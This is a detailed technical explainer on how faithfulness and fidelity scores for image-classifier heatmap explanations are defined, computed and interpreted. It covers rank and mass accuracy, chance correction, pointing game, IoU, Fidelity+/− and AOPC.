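# Fidelity scores for heatmap explanations: what they measure and how to read a value between 0 and 1

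## What a heatmap explanation claims and what it means to be faithful

A heatmap explanation is a grid of numbers that records how much each pixel of a picture contributed to one output of a trained model. Software usually displays the grid as a layer of colour over the picture to show which parts supposedly led the model to its answer. Researchers make heatmaps for classifiers of photographs, tissue samples and medical scans, and grade them with numerical scores, many of which run from 0 to 1. Most of these scores are meant to measure fidelity, or faithfulness, which is how closely a heatmap matches what the model did.

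### From class score to heatmap

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a number, called a class score, for each category it has learned. A last step, the softmax, usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.97 for "cow". A heatmap concerns one of these numbers for one picture, and the choice of number matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw class scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointing out that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

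A heatmap gives each pixel a value, called its relevance. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) asked that the relevances of all pixels add up, at least approximately, to the model's output. A positive value then means evidence for the class, and a negative value means evidence against it. A study of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, scales the values to between −1 and 1 and shows evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue.

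An explanation method is the procedure that produces a heatmap from a trained model and an input. Four kinds dominate the literature on scoring:

- Gradient methods measure how fast the class score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues took the size of that rate of change as the pixel's relevance, using the largest value among the colour channels.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the feature maps of a late layer of the network, which are small grids that respond to visual patterns. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score, adds the maps up and keeps only the positive values. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks they used), and software stretches it to the size of the image.
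- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a baseline, typically a black image, to the actual picture and accumulates the gradients on the way. The relevances add up exactly to the difference in output between the picture and the baseline.
- Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, the method of Bach and colleagues, starts from the output and passes it back through the network layer by layer. In its basic rule each neuron receives a share in proportion to what it had fed forward, and the total stays the same down to the pixels.

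These four approaches compute different quantities. In a toy model with a single input, suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives the input no relevance, although the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Integrated Gradients, starting from 0, gives it a relevance of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues used this case against plain gradients. They also described a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with both baselines at 0. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley–Shubik rule, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

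A heatmap makes a claim about the model, but what it claims depends on the method that produced it. All heatmaps also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a language-model paper whose definitions are now also used in work on images, calls this the linearity assumption. A network that responds to a head and legs together, but to neither alone, violates the independence assumption. The paper concludes only that heatmaps can be faithful "under certain circumstances".

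### Faithful is not the same as convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes a faithful heatmap more concretely, as one that marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

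Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. A heatmap that highlights the grass is faithful, even though it looks wrong. One that highlights the cow looks right but is unfaithful, and it is more harmful because it would persuade a user that the classifier recognises the cow itself. The user would discover the mistake when the classifier failed on a cow somewhere without grass, such as a beach.

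The example is based on a real model. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels. We would expect this pattern from a model that relies on grass, but three photographs cannot establish that it does, since the test did not remove the grass from the first one. Later experiments controlled the context. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that answers questions about images reported absent objects in 56 to 65% of test cases that kept only the objects' usual surroundings or cues.

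A person cannot tell whether a heatmap is faithful just by looking at it. For a photo of a cow on grass, a heatmap that highlights the grass could come from a bad classifier and a good explanation method, or from a good classifier and a bad method. A heatmap that highlights the cow could mean that both work, or that both fail and their errors cancel. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe these four cases in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. They find that a person who judges the heatmap by its appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of them.

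An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

### What "fidelity" refers to

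Many authors write "fidelity" where others write "faithfulness". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) defines fidelity as how well an explanation "agrees with the way the model actually works". It then restates this as giving high relevance to features whose removal greatly reduces the model's confidence. The restatement is close to a procedure for measuring the property described in the first definition, and the two are easy to confuse.

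"Fidelity" also has other meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg report that when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree built to imitate a neural network, fidelity means the share of the network's decisions that the tree reproduces. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) uses the name for a group of four scores. One widely used score, called simply "faithfulness", is a correlation between the relevance of pixels and the change in output when each is altered. Another, "infidelity", is an average squared error, so lower is better and the value can exceed 1.

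A reported "fidelity of 0.8" therefore has no fixed meaning until the reader knows the formula. It is safest to use "faithfulness" for the property and "fidelity score" for any number that estimates it from how the output changes when pixels change. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the property itself is only partly specified. On their account, scores that rank the same two explanations in opposite order can reflect different choices about what the general requirement leaves open, such as which altered inputs to compare with the original, and need not be faulty measurements of one thing.

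### Two families of score

Localisation scores measure how much of the heatmap falls inside a ground-truth mask, the set of pixels the evaluator treats as relevant. The simplest, the pointing game, checks whether the pixel with the highest relevance lies in the mask. Rank accuracy measures the share of top-ranked pixels that lie in the mask, and mass accuracy measures the share of total relevance that does. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) defines both. Once the heatmap exists, the evaluator can compute these scores without running the classifier again.

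Fidelity scores need no mask, but they require running the classifier many times. The evaluator removes pixels in the heatmap's order of relevance, for instance by painting them grey, and records the classifier's output after each step. If the heatmap has picked out the pixels that matter, the output should fall quickly.

For the cow classifier, the two families of scores rank the heatmaps in opposite order. A localisation score, which compares each heatmap with a mask drawn around the cow, is high for the heatmap on the cow and near zero for the one on the grass. A pixel-removal score is higher for the heatmap on the grass, because removing the grass makes the classifier's output drop sharply, while removing the cow barely changes it.

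Sundararajan and colleagues objected to both families of test, including removal, in 2017. A marked region leaves out context that the model may legitimately use. A picture with parts removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could drop only because the input is strange. They could find no experimental test that separated such artefacts from faults in the model or the explanation method, so they turned to axioms, which are mathematical conditions that any good method should meet. Scores are still needed alongside axioms. Tomsett and colleagues note that a heatmap giving every pixel the same relevance satisfies several of the proposed conditions but is useless.

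### Is a match with the mask evidence of faithfulness?

Authors disagree about what a localisation score measures. *SL-CBM* (2026) measures how much heatmaps overlap with segmentation masks and calls the result "locality faithfulness". *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) lists localisation separately from faithfulness, but defines it as the ability to highlight the regions that most influence the model's decision, which is almost a definition of faithfulness.

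*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) classifies rank accuracy and mass accuracy as localisation metrics and describes the aim of such scores as "agnostic to model fidelity". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no test of faithfulness should use human-provided labels, because these labels reflect people's views of what the model should do, and an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

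Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested the second view in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a brain tumour classifier on MRI slices twice, once normally and once with an added incentive for Grad-CAM heatmaps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The added incentive raised mass accuracy, measured against tumour outlines drawn by radiologists, from 11% to 18%. But of three scores based on removing or restoring pixels, one improved, one got worse and one stayed at 0.57.

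The result is more suggestive than conclusive. The removal scores changed by no more than their spread across the five splits of the data, so they show no clear movement in either direction. The study also compares two different networks, and the second may actually have relied more on the tumour. The study does show that localisation can clearly improve without a clear gain in fidelity scores, on a dataset where earlier work had found that the tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour.

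The most convincing of the three positions is a middle one, which DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, sets out in the online catalogue accompanying the review by Dembinsky and colleagues. Agreement with the mask measures fidelity if the process that generated the images fixes a single valid reason for each answer, and plausibility if people drew the mask. Arras and colleagues reason similarly. They reject localisation as a test on ordinary photographs, where the background may carry information, but defend it for computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes on a uniform grey surface, where the answer to a question has to come from the objects.

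Even with an artificial dataset, what the task requires can differ from what the network does. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that masks from such datasets may not reflect the model's decision process, and that a true mask would require perfect knowledge of the model.

For a real classifier, the premise can at least be tested. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammograms, tests separately whether the heatmap marks the pixels the classifier uses and whether the classifier uses the lesion at all. For the second question, the evaluators fill in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and measure how far the class score drops. They then subtract the average drop from doing the same to up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If the difference is around zero, a heatmap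 that covers the lesion does not count in favor of the explanation method. A positive difference makes comparing the heatmap with the lesion mask more informative, although the classifier may still be using other tissue as well.

### One heatmap or the average of many

Published scores are mostly averages over a set of test images. Tomsett and colleagues observe that existing scores assess the explanation method, while people often care about the individual explanation. A radiologist reading one scan, for example, wants to know about the heatmap for that scan. An average of 0.7 could come from a thousand heatmaps that all score about 0.7, or from seven hundred that score 1 and three hundred that score 0. In the second case, the radiologist can infer from the average that a heatmap has a 70% chance of being perfect, but not whether this one is.

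Some procedures cannot grade a single heatmap. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) deletes the pixels marked most relevant from every training image, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. This gives one score for the explanation method as a whole.

An average fidelity score is also specific to the model and images used to compute it. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and they propose asking how faithful it is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs. A method could then be trustworthy on one kind of scan but not on another, even with the same classifier.

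## Rank accuracy and mass accuracy: how the 0-to-1 scores are computed and compared

Rank accuracy is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, and mass accuracy is the share of relevance that falls inside it. Both range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. How to interpret a particular value depends on the size of the mask and on a few choices made before the scores are computed.

### One value per pixel

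A colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), and most explanation methods give each of the three its own relevance. Both scores need a single value per pixel, and mass accuracy also needs that value not to be negative. Arras and colleagues call the step that produces it pooling. They found no consensus on how to do it and tried ten versions. Suppose a pixel has a relevance of 3 for red, −4 for green and 0 for blue. Six of the versions turn it into these values:

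| Pooling | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the channels, then drop the sign | 1 |
| Add the channels, then replace a negative sum with 0 | 0 |
| Take the largest absolute value | 4 |
| Add the absolute values | 7 |
| Take the Euclidean length (square root of the sum of squares) | 5 |
| Take the square of that length | 25 |

The other four versions set negative channel values to 0 before they start.

Using squared lengths instead of Euclidean lengths can change mass accuracy a good deal. Take a picture of 100 pixels in which ten mask pixels each have a Euclidean length of 3, thirty background pixels each have a length of 1, and the rest have a length of 0. The mask contains 30 of the 60 units of relevance, so mass accuracy is 0.5. With squared lengths, the mask contains 90 of 120 units and mass accuracy is 0.75, even though the model and the explanation method are the same. Rank accuracy is 1 in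 both cases because squaring non-negative numbers doesn't change their order.

Arras and colleagues report the pooling that gave the highest result for each explanation method and score. Squared lengths worked best for mass accuracy and the largest absolute value for rank accuracy. A later study that pools differently may get lower mass accuracies from equally good heatmaps.

Editing a heatmap for display can have a similar effect. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated photographs and scored its heatmaps against the regions that an editing tool had been told to change. For one kind of heatmap, they also scored the display version, which suppresses the weak background. Mass accuracy rose from 0.278 for the raw version to 0.476 for the display version, while a different measure of overlap fell from 0.486 to 0.434.

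### The two formulas

To compute mass accuracy, the evaluator adds up the pooled relevance of the mask pixels and divides by the pooled relevance of all pixels:

mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / relevance in the whole image

Rank accuracy takes a few more steps. The evaluator counts the pixels in the mask and calls this number K, sorts all pixels of the image by relevance, keeps the K highest, and counts how many of them lie in the mask:

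rank accuracy = number of the K highest-ranked pixels inside the mask / K

Both ratios lie between 0 and 1. The mask is part of the image, so if no pixel has negative relevance, the mask holds between none and all of the total relevance. Likewise, between 0 and K of the K highest-ranked pixels can lie in the mask. The program in Arras's *Code to evaluate XAI explanation methods* stops with an error if a pooled value is negative or a score falls outside the range.

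Ties can affect rank accuracy. If only four pixels have any relevance and the mask has ten, six of the top ten places go to pixels with a relevance of 0, and the score depends on the order in which the sorting routine lists them. The code has no special rule for ties.

### Negative relevance and empty heatmaps

Mass accuracy can fall outside the range 0 to 1 when the sums include negative values. Suppose the mask holds a relevance of 6, one background pixel has 2 and another has −4. The total is 4, so the ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. If the mask holds the −4 and the background holds the 6 and the 2, the ratio is −1. As positive and negative relevance come closer to cancelling out, the denominator approaches zero and the ratio can grow without limit in either direction.

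Two common ways to prevent this give different answers. In the case that produced 1.5, dropping the negative value gives 6/8, or 0.75, while taking absolute values gives 6/12, or 0.5. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses absolute values because it tests where the relevance lies, not its direction. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) counts only positive relevance. The PyPI description of Quantus, a software toolkit for scoring explanations, defines mass accuracy the same way. xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, a guide to a similar package for time series, gives the plain ratio with a range of 0 to 1, but that range holds only if the heatmap has no negative values.

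Quantus' *User guidelines* list the treatment of signs and the choice of normalisation among the settings that usually affect results significantly. Two published mass accuracies are therefore comparable only if both studies handled signs the same way. Scores that share a name may still not be comparable. *Attribution Through the Decoder*, for example, uses "attribution mass ratio" for two different quantities and warns readers not to compare them.

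Discarding the sign also discards the difference between evidence for the class and evidence against it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) therefore supplements rank accuracy with Dual-Polarity Precision, a score that accounts for where both kinds of evidence fall.

Mass accuracy is undefined for an empty heatmap, one with no relevance anywhere, because the formula divides zero by zero. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM returned all-zero heatmaps for some pictures, and they left those pictures out. Kuturin and colleagues tested RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture and watches the output. Only 5 of its 200 heatmaps had any positive relevance, so its localisation scores come from only those five pictures. Kuturin and colleagues also calculated a second set of averages that counts as zero every empty heatmap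 and every picture where the detector missed the edit. An average that leaves out empty heatmaps measures only the quality of the rest, so a user would also want to know how often heatmaps are empty.

### Two heatmaps that change places

The two scores can disagree about which of two heatmaps is better. Take a picture of 100 pixels with a mask of 10.

Heatmap A gives eight of the mask pixels a relevance of 1 each, two background pixels a relevance of 6 each, and all other pixels 0. These are the ten highest-ranked pixels, and eight of them lie in the mask, so rank accuracy is 0.8. The mask holds 8 of the 20 units of relevance, so mass accuracy is 0.4.

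Heatmap B gives 80 to a single mask pixel and 1 to each of twenty background pixels. The top ten pixels are that mask pixel and nine background pixels, so rank accuracy is 0.1. The mask holds 80 of the 100 units, so mass accuracy is 0.8.

A scores much higher than B on rank accuracy, but B scores higher on mass accuracy. Rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels, so A loses two of the top ten places to background pixels, and it would lose the same two if their relevance were 6,000. Mass accuracy uses the amounts, so those two pixels outweigh the eight correct ones. In B, one very high value is enough for a good mass accuracy, however badly the heatmap orders the other pixels.

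Something similar happens with real heatmaps. For questions about large objects in the dataset of Arras and colleagues, plain gradients and Grad-CAM had the same average rank accuracy, 0.55, but their mass accuracies were 0.82 and 0.29. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse, so we would expect some relevance to spill over the edge of the object, but pooling also contributes to the gap. The best-scoring version of the gradient method squared the gradients, and the pooling squared them again, so the 0.82 comes from the fourth power of the gradient, which strongly favours the highest peaks.

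Mass accuracy also varies more than rank accuracy. For Integrated Gradients, its standard deviation across questions was 0.27, against 0.18 for rank accuracy. Arras and colleagues expected this, because a few outliers with very high relevance can determine the score. It makes sense to report both scores, and to look at the heatmaps when the scores differ widely.

### What the bounded range is good for

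A score between 0 and 1 has practical advantages over raw relevance. Higher is always better, which is not true of every score in this field. The score has no units because the formulas divide relevance by relevance or pixels by pixels. Multiplying a whole heatmap by 1,000 changes neither rank accuracy nor mass accuracy.

Integrated Gradients and plain gradients compute different quantities, so their raw values are not comparable. Mass accuracy makes the two methods comparable by measuring the share of each heatmap's total that falls in the mask. Rank accuracy depends even less on the raw values, since it stays the same as long as the pixels keep the same order.

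Averaging mass accuracy over images also gives each image equal weight, however much total relevance its heatmap contains. Suppose one heatmap has 900 of its 1,000 units of relevance in the mask, and another has 1 of its 10. Their mass accuracies are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Adding up the relevance from both images first would give 901/1,010, or 0.89, and the second image would hardly count. *Attribution Through the Decoder* scores each image separately for this reason.

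These are good arithmetic reasons to use the range, but a score of 0.6 on one dataset is not necessarily better than 0.4 on another.

### The chance level depends on the size of the mask

A randomly generated heatmap contains no information about the picture or the model, but it will usually score above 0, and we can calculate how far above.

Suppose a heatmap's values are placed at random on an image of N pixels, K of which are in the mask. Each of the K top-ranked pixels then has a K/N chance of lying in the mask, so the average rank accuracy is K/N. The average mass accuracy is also K/N, because every pixel has the same expected share of the total, 1/N, and the mask contains K pixels.

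Both scores therefore have the same chance level, which is the area of the mask divided by the area of the image. In the 100-pixel example it is 0.1. Heatmap B's rank accuracy of 0.1 is what a random heatmap would get on average, even though B's mass accuracy is 0.8.

The masks of Arras and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their pictures of coloured shapes have 128 × 128, or 16,384, pixels. One kind of mask covers only the object that the question is about, and another covers every object in the scene. Deconvnet, an explanation method that passes the class score back through the network and keeps only positive signals, had almost the same rank accuracy on both:

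| Mask | Average size in pixels | Chance level | Deconvnet's rank accuracy | Multiple of chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in question | 428 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 8.0 | 0.19 |
| All objects | 2,654 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.4 | 0.08 |

The two accuracies look alike, but one is about eight times what a random heatmap would get and the other is less than one and a half times. The last column uses this formula:

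corrected score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The corrected score is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect match and negative below chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form. The correction helps readers interpret the scores but is not part of either score's definition, so corrected values need to be labeled as corrected. It is also approximate here, because it uses the average mask size, and the thousands of masks vary widely.

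The chance level is an average, so a single heatmap can beat it by luck. If every pixel gets an independent random value, the standard deviation of rank accuracy is about (1 − K/N)/√N, or less than 0.01 for a picture of this size. Real heatmaps are smoother, which makes the standard deviation larger. If a heatmap consists of only 64 large cells, one or two cells in the right place can decide the score, and the standard deviation is closer to 0.1. A rank accuracy of 0.2 for one coarse heatmap on a small mask may therefore mean very little, while an average of 0.2 over thousands of pictures is clearly above chance.

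Mask size can also vary within a dataset. *Beyond the Black Box* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2024) measured rank accuracy on chest X-rays, where the mask outlines the diseased areas for COVID-19 patients but covers the whole lungs for healthy people. A random heatmap would therefore tend to score higher on X-rays of healthy people.

### Published corrections and baselines

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports lift, a version of mass accuracy that takes chance into account. Lift is the share of relevance inside the target divided by the share of the image that the target covers, so a heatmap with the same relevance everywhere has a lift of 1. The paper tests its explanation method on everyday photographs with boxes around the objects, and on brain scans with outlines of the tumours. The median share of relevance inside the target was 78.3% for the photographs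 and 4.8% for the scans, but the median lift was higher for the scans (2.31) than for the photographs (1.71).

Lift also helps identify scores that look better than they are. On the photographs, a method called Eigen-CAM had a median of 49.4% of its relevance inside the boxes, but its median lift was 1.02, about the same as for a blank heatmap.

However, lift has no common upper limit. The objects in the photographs cover 44% of the image on average, and for an object of that size even a perfect heatmap cannot exceed a lift of about 2.3. For a tumour that covers 3% of a scan, the limit is above 30. Lift measures how many times better than chance a heatmap is, while the corrected score measures how much of the possible improvement over chance it achieves, so the two can rank heatmaps differently. A mass accuracy of 0.78 on a photograph whose object covers 44% of the image gives a lift of about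 1.8 and a corrected score of 0.61. A mass accuracy of 0.048 on a scan whose tumour covers 2% of the image gives a higher lift, 2.4, but a corrected score of only 0.03. A radiologist would probably want to know that 95% of the relevance lies outside the tumour, which is easy to miss from the lift alone. Reports are clearest when they give the raw score and the average mask area, from which a reader can estimate both lift and the corrected score.

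The chance level is the same for two explanation methods scored on one image with one mask, so it doesn't change their order. It matters when comparing scores from different masks or judging whether any of the methods is good.

Chance correction is also available for related scores. The time series package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) includes two scores that measure how well relevance separates points inside the mask from those outside, with an option to remove the effect of mask size.

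Another solution is to score a random heatmap along with the real ones. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) did this for a classifier of photographs. The random heatmap placed 0.425 of its positive relevance inside the object, the best method placed 0.651 there, and a method that hides one patch of the picture at a time placed 0.499. When the scores are rescaled so that the random heatmap gets 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, the best method gets 0.39 and the patch-hiding method gets 0.13.

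A random heatmap may be too easy to beat. Kuturin and colleagues also scored a blob in the centre of the picture and a map of the picture's edges, which contain information about where objects tend to be but none about the detector. Mass accuracy was 0.168 for the random heatmap, 0.216 for the blob and 0.252 for the edges, while the best explanation method reached 0.287. A simple edge filter therefore achieves most of that method's lead over random noise. For this reason, Kuturin and colleagues compare each method with the best baseline that ignores the model, which is a better test than comparing it with chance when the pictures have a typical layout.

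### The top of the range and the steps in between

A copy of the mask always scores 1, but a faithful heatmap may not. Suppose that a classifier uses only four of the ten mask pixels in a 100-pixel picture, and that the heatmap gives these four a high relevance and every other pixel a tiny random value. Mass accuracy is close to 1. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the ten highest-ranked pixels that lie in the mask. The four used pixels fill four of those places, and the other six go to random pixels from the remaining 96, of which 6 are in the mask. The expected rank accuracy of this faithful heatmap is therefore (4 + 6 × 6/96)/10, or about 0.44.

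Mass accuracy requires only that most of the relevance lie in the mask, not that it cover the whole object. Rank accuracy, as the example shows, falls when the model uses only part of the object, although Arras and colleagues describe both scores as requiring only that the "major" part of the relevance lie in the mask. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) acknowledges the same problem in its own comparison with object outlines, since a classifier may need only a face, not the whole body. It also lists the scores of a few trivial heatmaps and of the mask itself to show where the ends of each scale lie.

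Arras and colleagues leave open whether any method could reach 1 on their smaller masks. They suggest that the model's uncertainty may be one obstacle, since a network that is uncertain between objects may be using several of them. A score of 0.8 could thus reflect a flawed heatmap, or a perfect one for a model that uses areas outside the mask a fifth of the time. Fidelity scores have a similar problem, because the model limits which values are attainable.

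Equal increases in a score do not correspond to equal improvements either. If the background of a heatmap always holds 1 unit of relevance, raising mass accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 requires the relevance in the mask to grow from 1 unit to 1.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 requires growth from 4 units to 9. For rank accuracy, the number of pixels that an increase represents depends on the size of the mask. The single-object masks of Arras and colleagues range from 40 to 2,040 pixels, so an increase of 0.1 means 4 more correct pixels on the smallest mask and 204 more on the largest.

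### The pointing game and intersection over union

Two older scores also compare heatmaps with masks. The pointing game counts a hit if a heatmap's peak lies inside the mask and a miss if it doesn't. *xAI-CV* (2025) defines the score over many pictures as the number of hits divided by hits plus misses. Intersection over union (IoU) marks all heatmap pixels above some threshold, then divides the number of pixels in both the marked area and the mask by the number in at least one of them.

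For the two heatmaps from the 100-pixel example, the scores are as follows:

| Score | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pointing game | 0 | 1 |
| IoU, threshold at half the maximum | 0 | 0.10 |
| IoU, threshold just above 0 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The pointing game has the same chance level as rank and mass accuracy, K/N, because a random peak is equally likely to be anywhere. It is easy to compute, but it uses only the location of the heatmap's peak, and a baseline that ignores the model can do well at it. In the study by Kuturin and colleagues, the edge map scored 0.650 and beat every explanation method that returned a usable heatmap for all 200 pictures.

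Coarse heatmaps are at a disadvantage in the pointing game. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that when software stretches a small grid to the size of the image, the peak always falls at the centre of a cell. A target smaller than a cell can lie between the centres, where no heatmap from that grid can hit it. The pituitary tumours in their scans cover 1.4% of the image on average, slightly less than one cell of an 8 × 8 grid. Grad-CAM hit 1.3% of them, about the rate expected by chance. Adding a 30 × 30 grid to the team's own method raised its hit rate on these tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%.

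IoU depends so heavily on the threshold that changing it in the table above changes which heatmap scores higher. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues set it at half the maximum. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) uses Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of disturbances in electrical signals, selects the top K points, where K is the number of points in the mask. With that rule, IoU is rank accuracy on a different scale. If rank accuracy is r, the overlap is rK points and the union is 2K − rK, so IoU equals r/(2 − r). A rank accuracy of 0.8 becomes an IoU of 0.67.

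Arras and colleagues object that IoU favours heatmaps that cover the whole object, although a classifier may rely on only parts of it. Rank accuracy has some of the same bias, as the formula r/(2 − r) shows, and mass accuracy is the only one of the three that avoids it. The bias can be strong with a fixed threshold. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested their method on photographs and found a median of 78% of its relevance inside the boxes, but an average IoU of 26%. For Grad-CAM++, a rival method, the figures were 65% and 43%. They argue that a diffuse heatmap fills a large box better than a compact one. This explanation favours their own method, but their results for small objects support it, because their method had the highest IoU when the object covered less than a tenth of the picture.

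## Fidelity scores from removing pixels: formulas and the range a model allows

Fidelity scores are calculated from a model's outputs, so the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model and the picture. Many of these scores do not range from 0 to 1, and for those that do, it may be impossible for any heatmap to score 1.

### Removing the highlighted pixels or keeping only them

Two of the simplest scores come from research on graph neural networks, which process molecules and other structures made of linked parts. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls them Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. For a picture, the evaluator selects the most relevant pixels, say the top 20%, and makes one copy without them and another that contains nothing else. Then:

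Fidelity+ = output for the original − output without the selected pixels

Fidelity− = output for the original − output with only the selected pixels

The output here is the probability of the class the model predicted for the original image. Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.2 without the selected pixels and 0.85 with only those pixels. Fidelity+ is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and Fidelity− is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+, because the prediction depended on the selected pixels, and a low Fidelity−, because those pixels were nearly enough on their own.

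Both scores can be negative, since removing part of a picture sometimes raises the probability. In the survey's experiments, the explanation method SubgraphX had an average Fidelity− of −0.11 on one dataset of short texts, so the model was on average more confident when it received only the selected parts. The survey treats lower values as better, even below 0. But if the selected part should reproduce the original output, 0 is the ideal and −0.11 is a small error.

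*GInX-Eval* (2023) takes absolute values, so scores cannot be negative. But a Fidelity+ of 0.3 can then mean that the probability either fell or rose by 0.3, so a heatmap that highlights evidence against the class can score as well as one that highlights evidence for it.

A coarser version of Fidelity+, defined in *Zorro* (2021), scores an input 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the share of inputs whose class changed. This version does run from 0 to 1, but it ignores how far the probability falls. In a model with two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 scores 0, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 scores 1.

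Fidelity+ also depends on how much of the input the evaluator selects. *Zorro* points out that an explanation consisting of the entire input gets the maximum score. The survey therefore recommends comparing methods at the same sparsity, which is the share of the input left unselected.

The explanation with the best score may not be the best one. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) deleted more and more links from correct explanations of artificial graphs. In one test, Fidelity+ rose at first and peaked when half of the correct links were missing.

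Research on text uses other names for the same formulas. Shanklin and colleagues list "comprehensiveness", which equals Fidelity+, and "sufficiency", which equals Fidelity− and is therefore better when low.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *DANCE*, use "fidelity" for another quantity, the negative logarithm of the model's output when it sees only the kept pixels. It is 0 if that output is 1, about 0.7 if it is 0.5 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Lower values are better, and there is no upper limit. Lu and colleagues keep the top 20% of pixels for every method, because a heatmap that marked everything would otherwise score best.

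### Removing pixels step by step

A single removal tests only one selection size. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, removed pixels in many small steps instead. They divided each picture into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the squares by relevance and filled them with random colours one after another, starting with the most relevant. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in output:

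AOPC = sum of [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)] for k = 0 to L, divided by L + 1

Here f is the model's output, x₀ is the original picture, xₖ is the picture after k steps, and L is the number of steps. Samek and colleagues averaged the result over 5,040 pictures per dataset.

Suppose the output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 over three steps. The falls from the starting value are 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, so AOPC is 2.0/4, or 0.5. The term for k = 0 is always zero, which lowers the maximum. Even if removing the first square brought the output down to 0 and it stayed there, AOPC would be 0.675 rather than 0.9. With the 100 steps that Samek and colleagues used, the zero term lowers the maximum by only about 1%.

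*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the zero term and divides by L, which changes the score in this example from 0.5 to 0.67. It also removes the entire input, while Samek and colleagues remove 100 squares, which cover 15.7% of the picture. AOPC values from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

An evaluator can also remove the least relevant pixels first. The output should then stay high for many steps, so a low AOPC is better. Edin and colleagues call the most-relevant-first version comprehensiveness and the least-relevant-first version sufficiency, although other authors use these words for the single-step scores.

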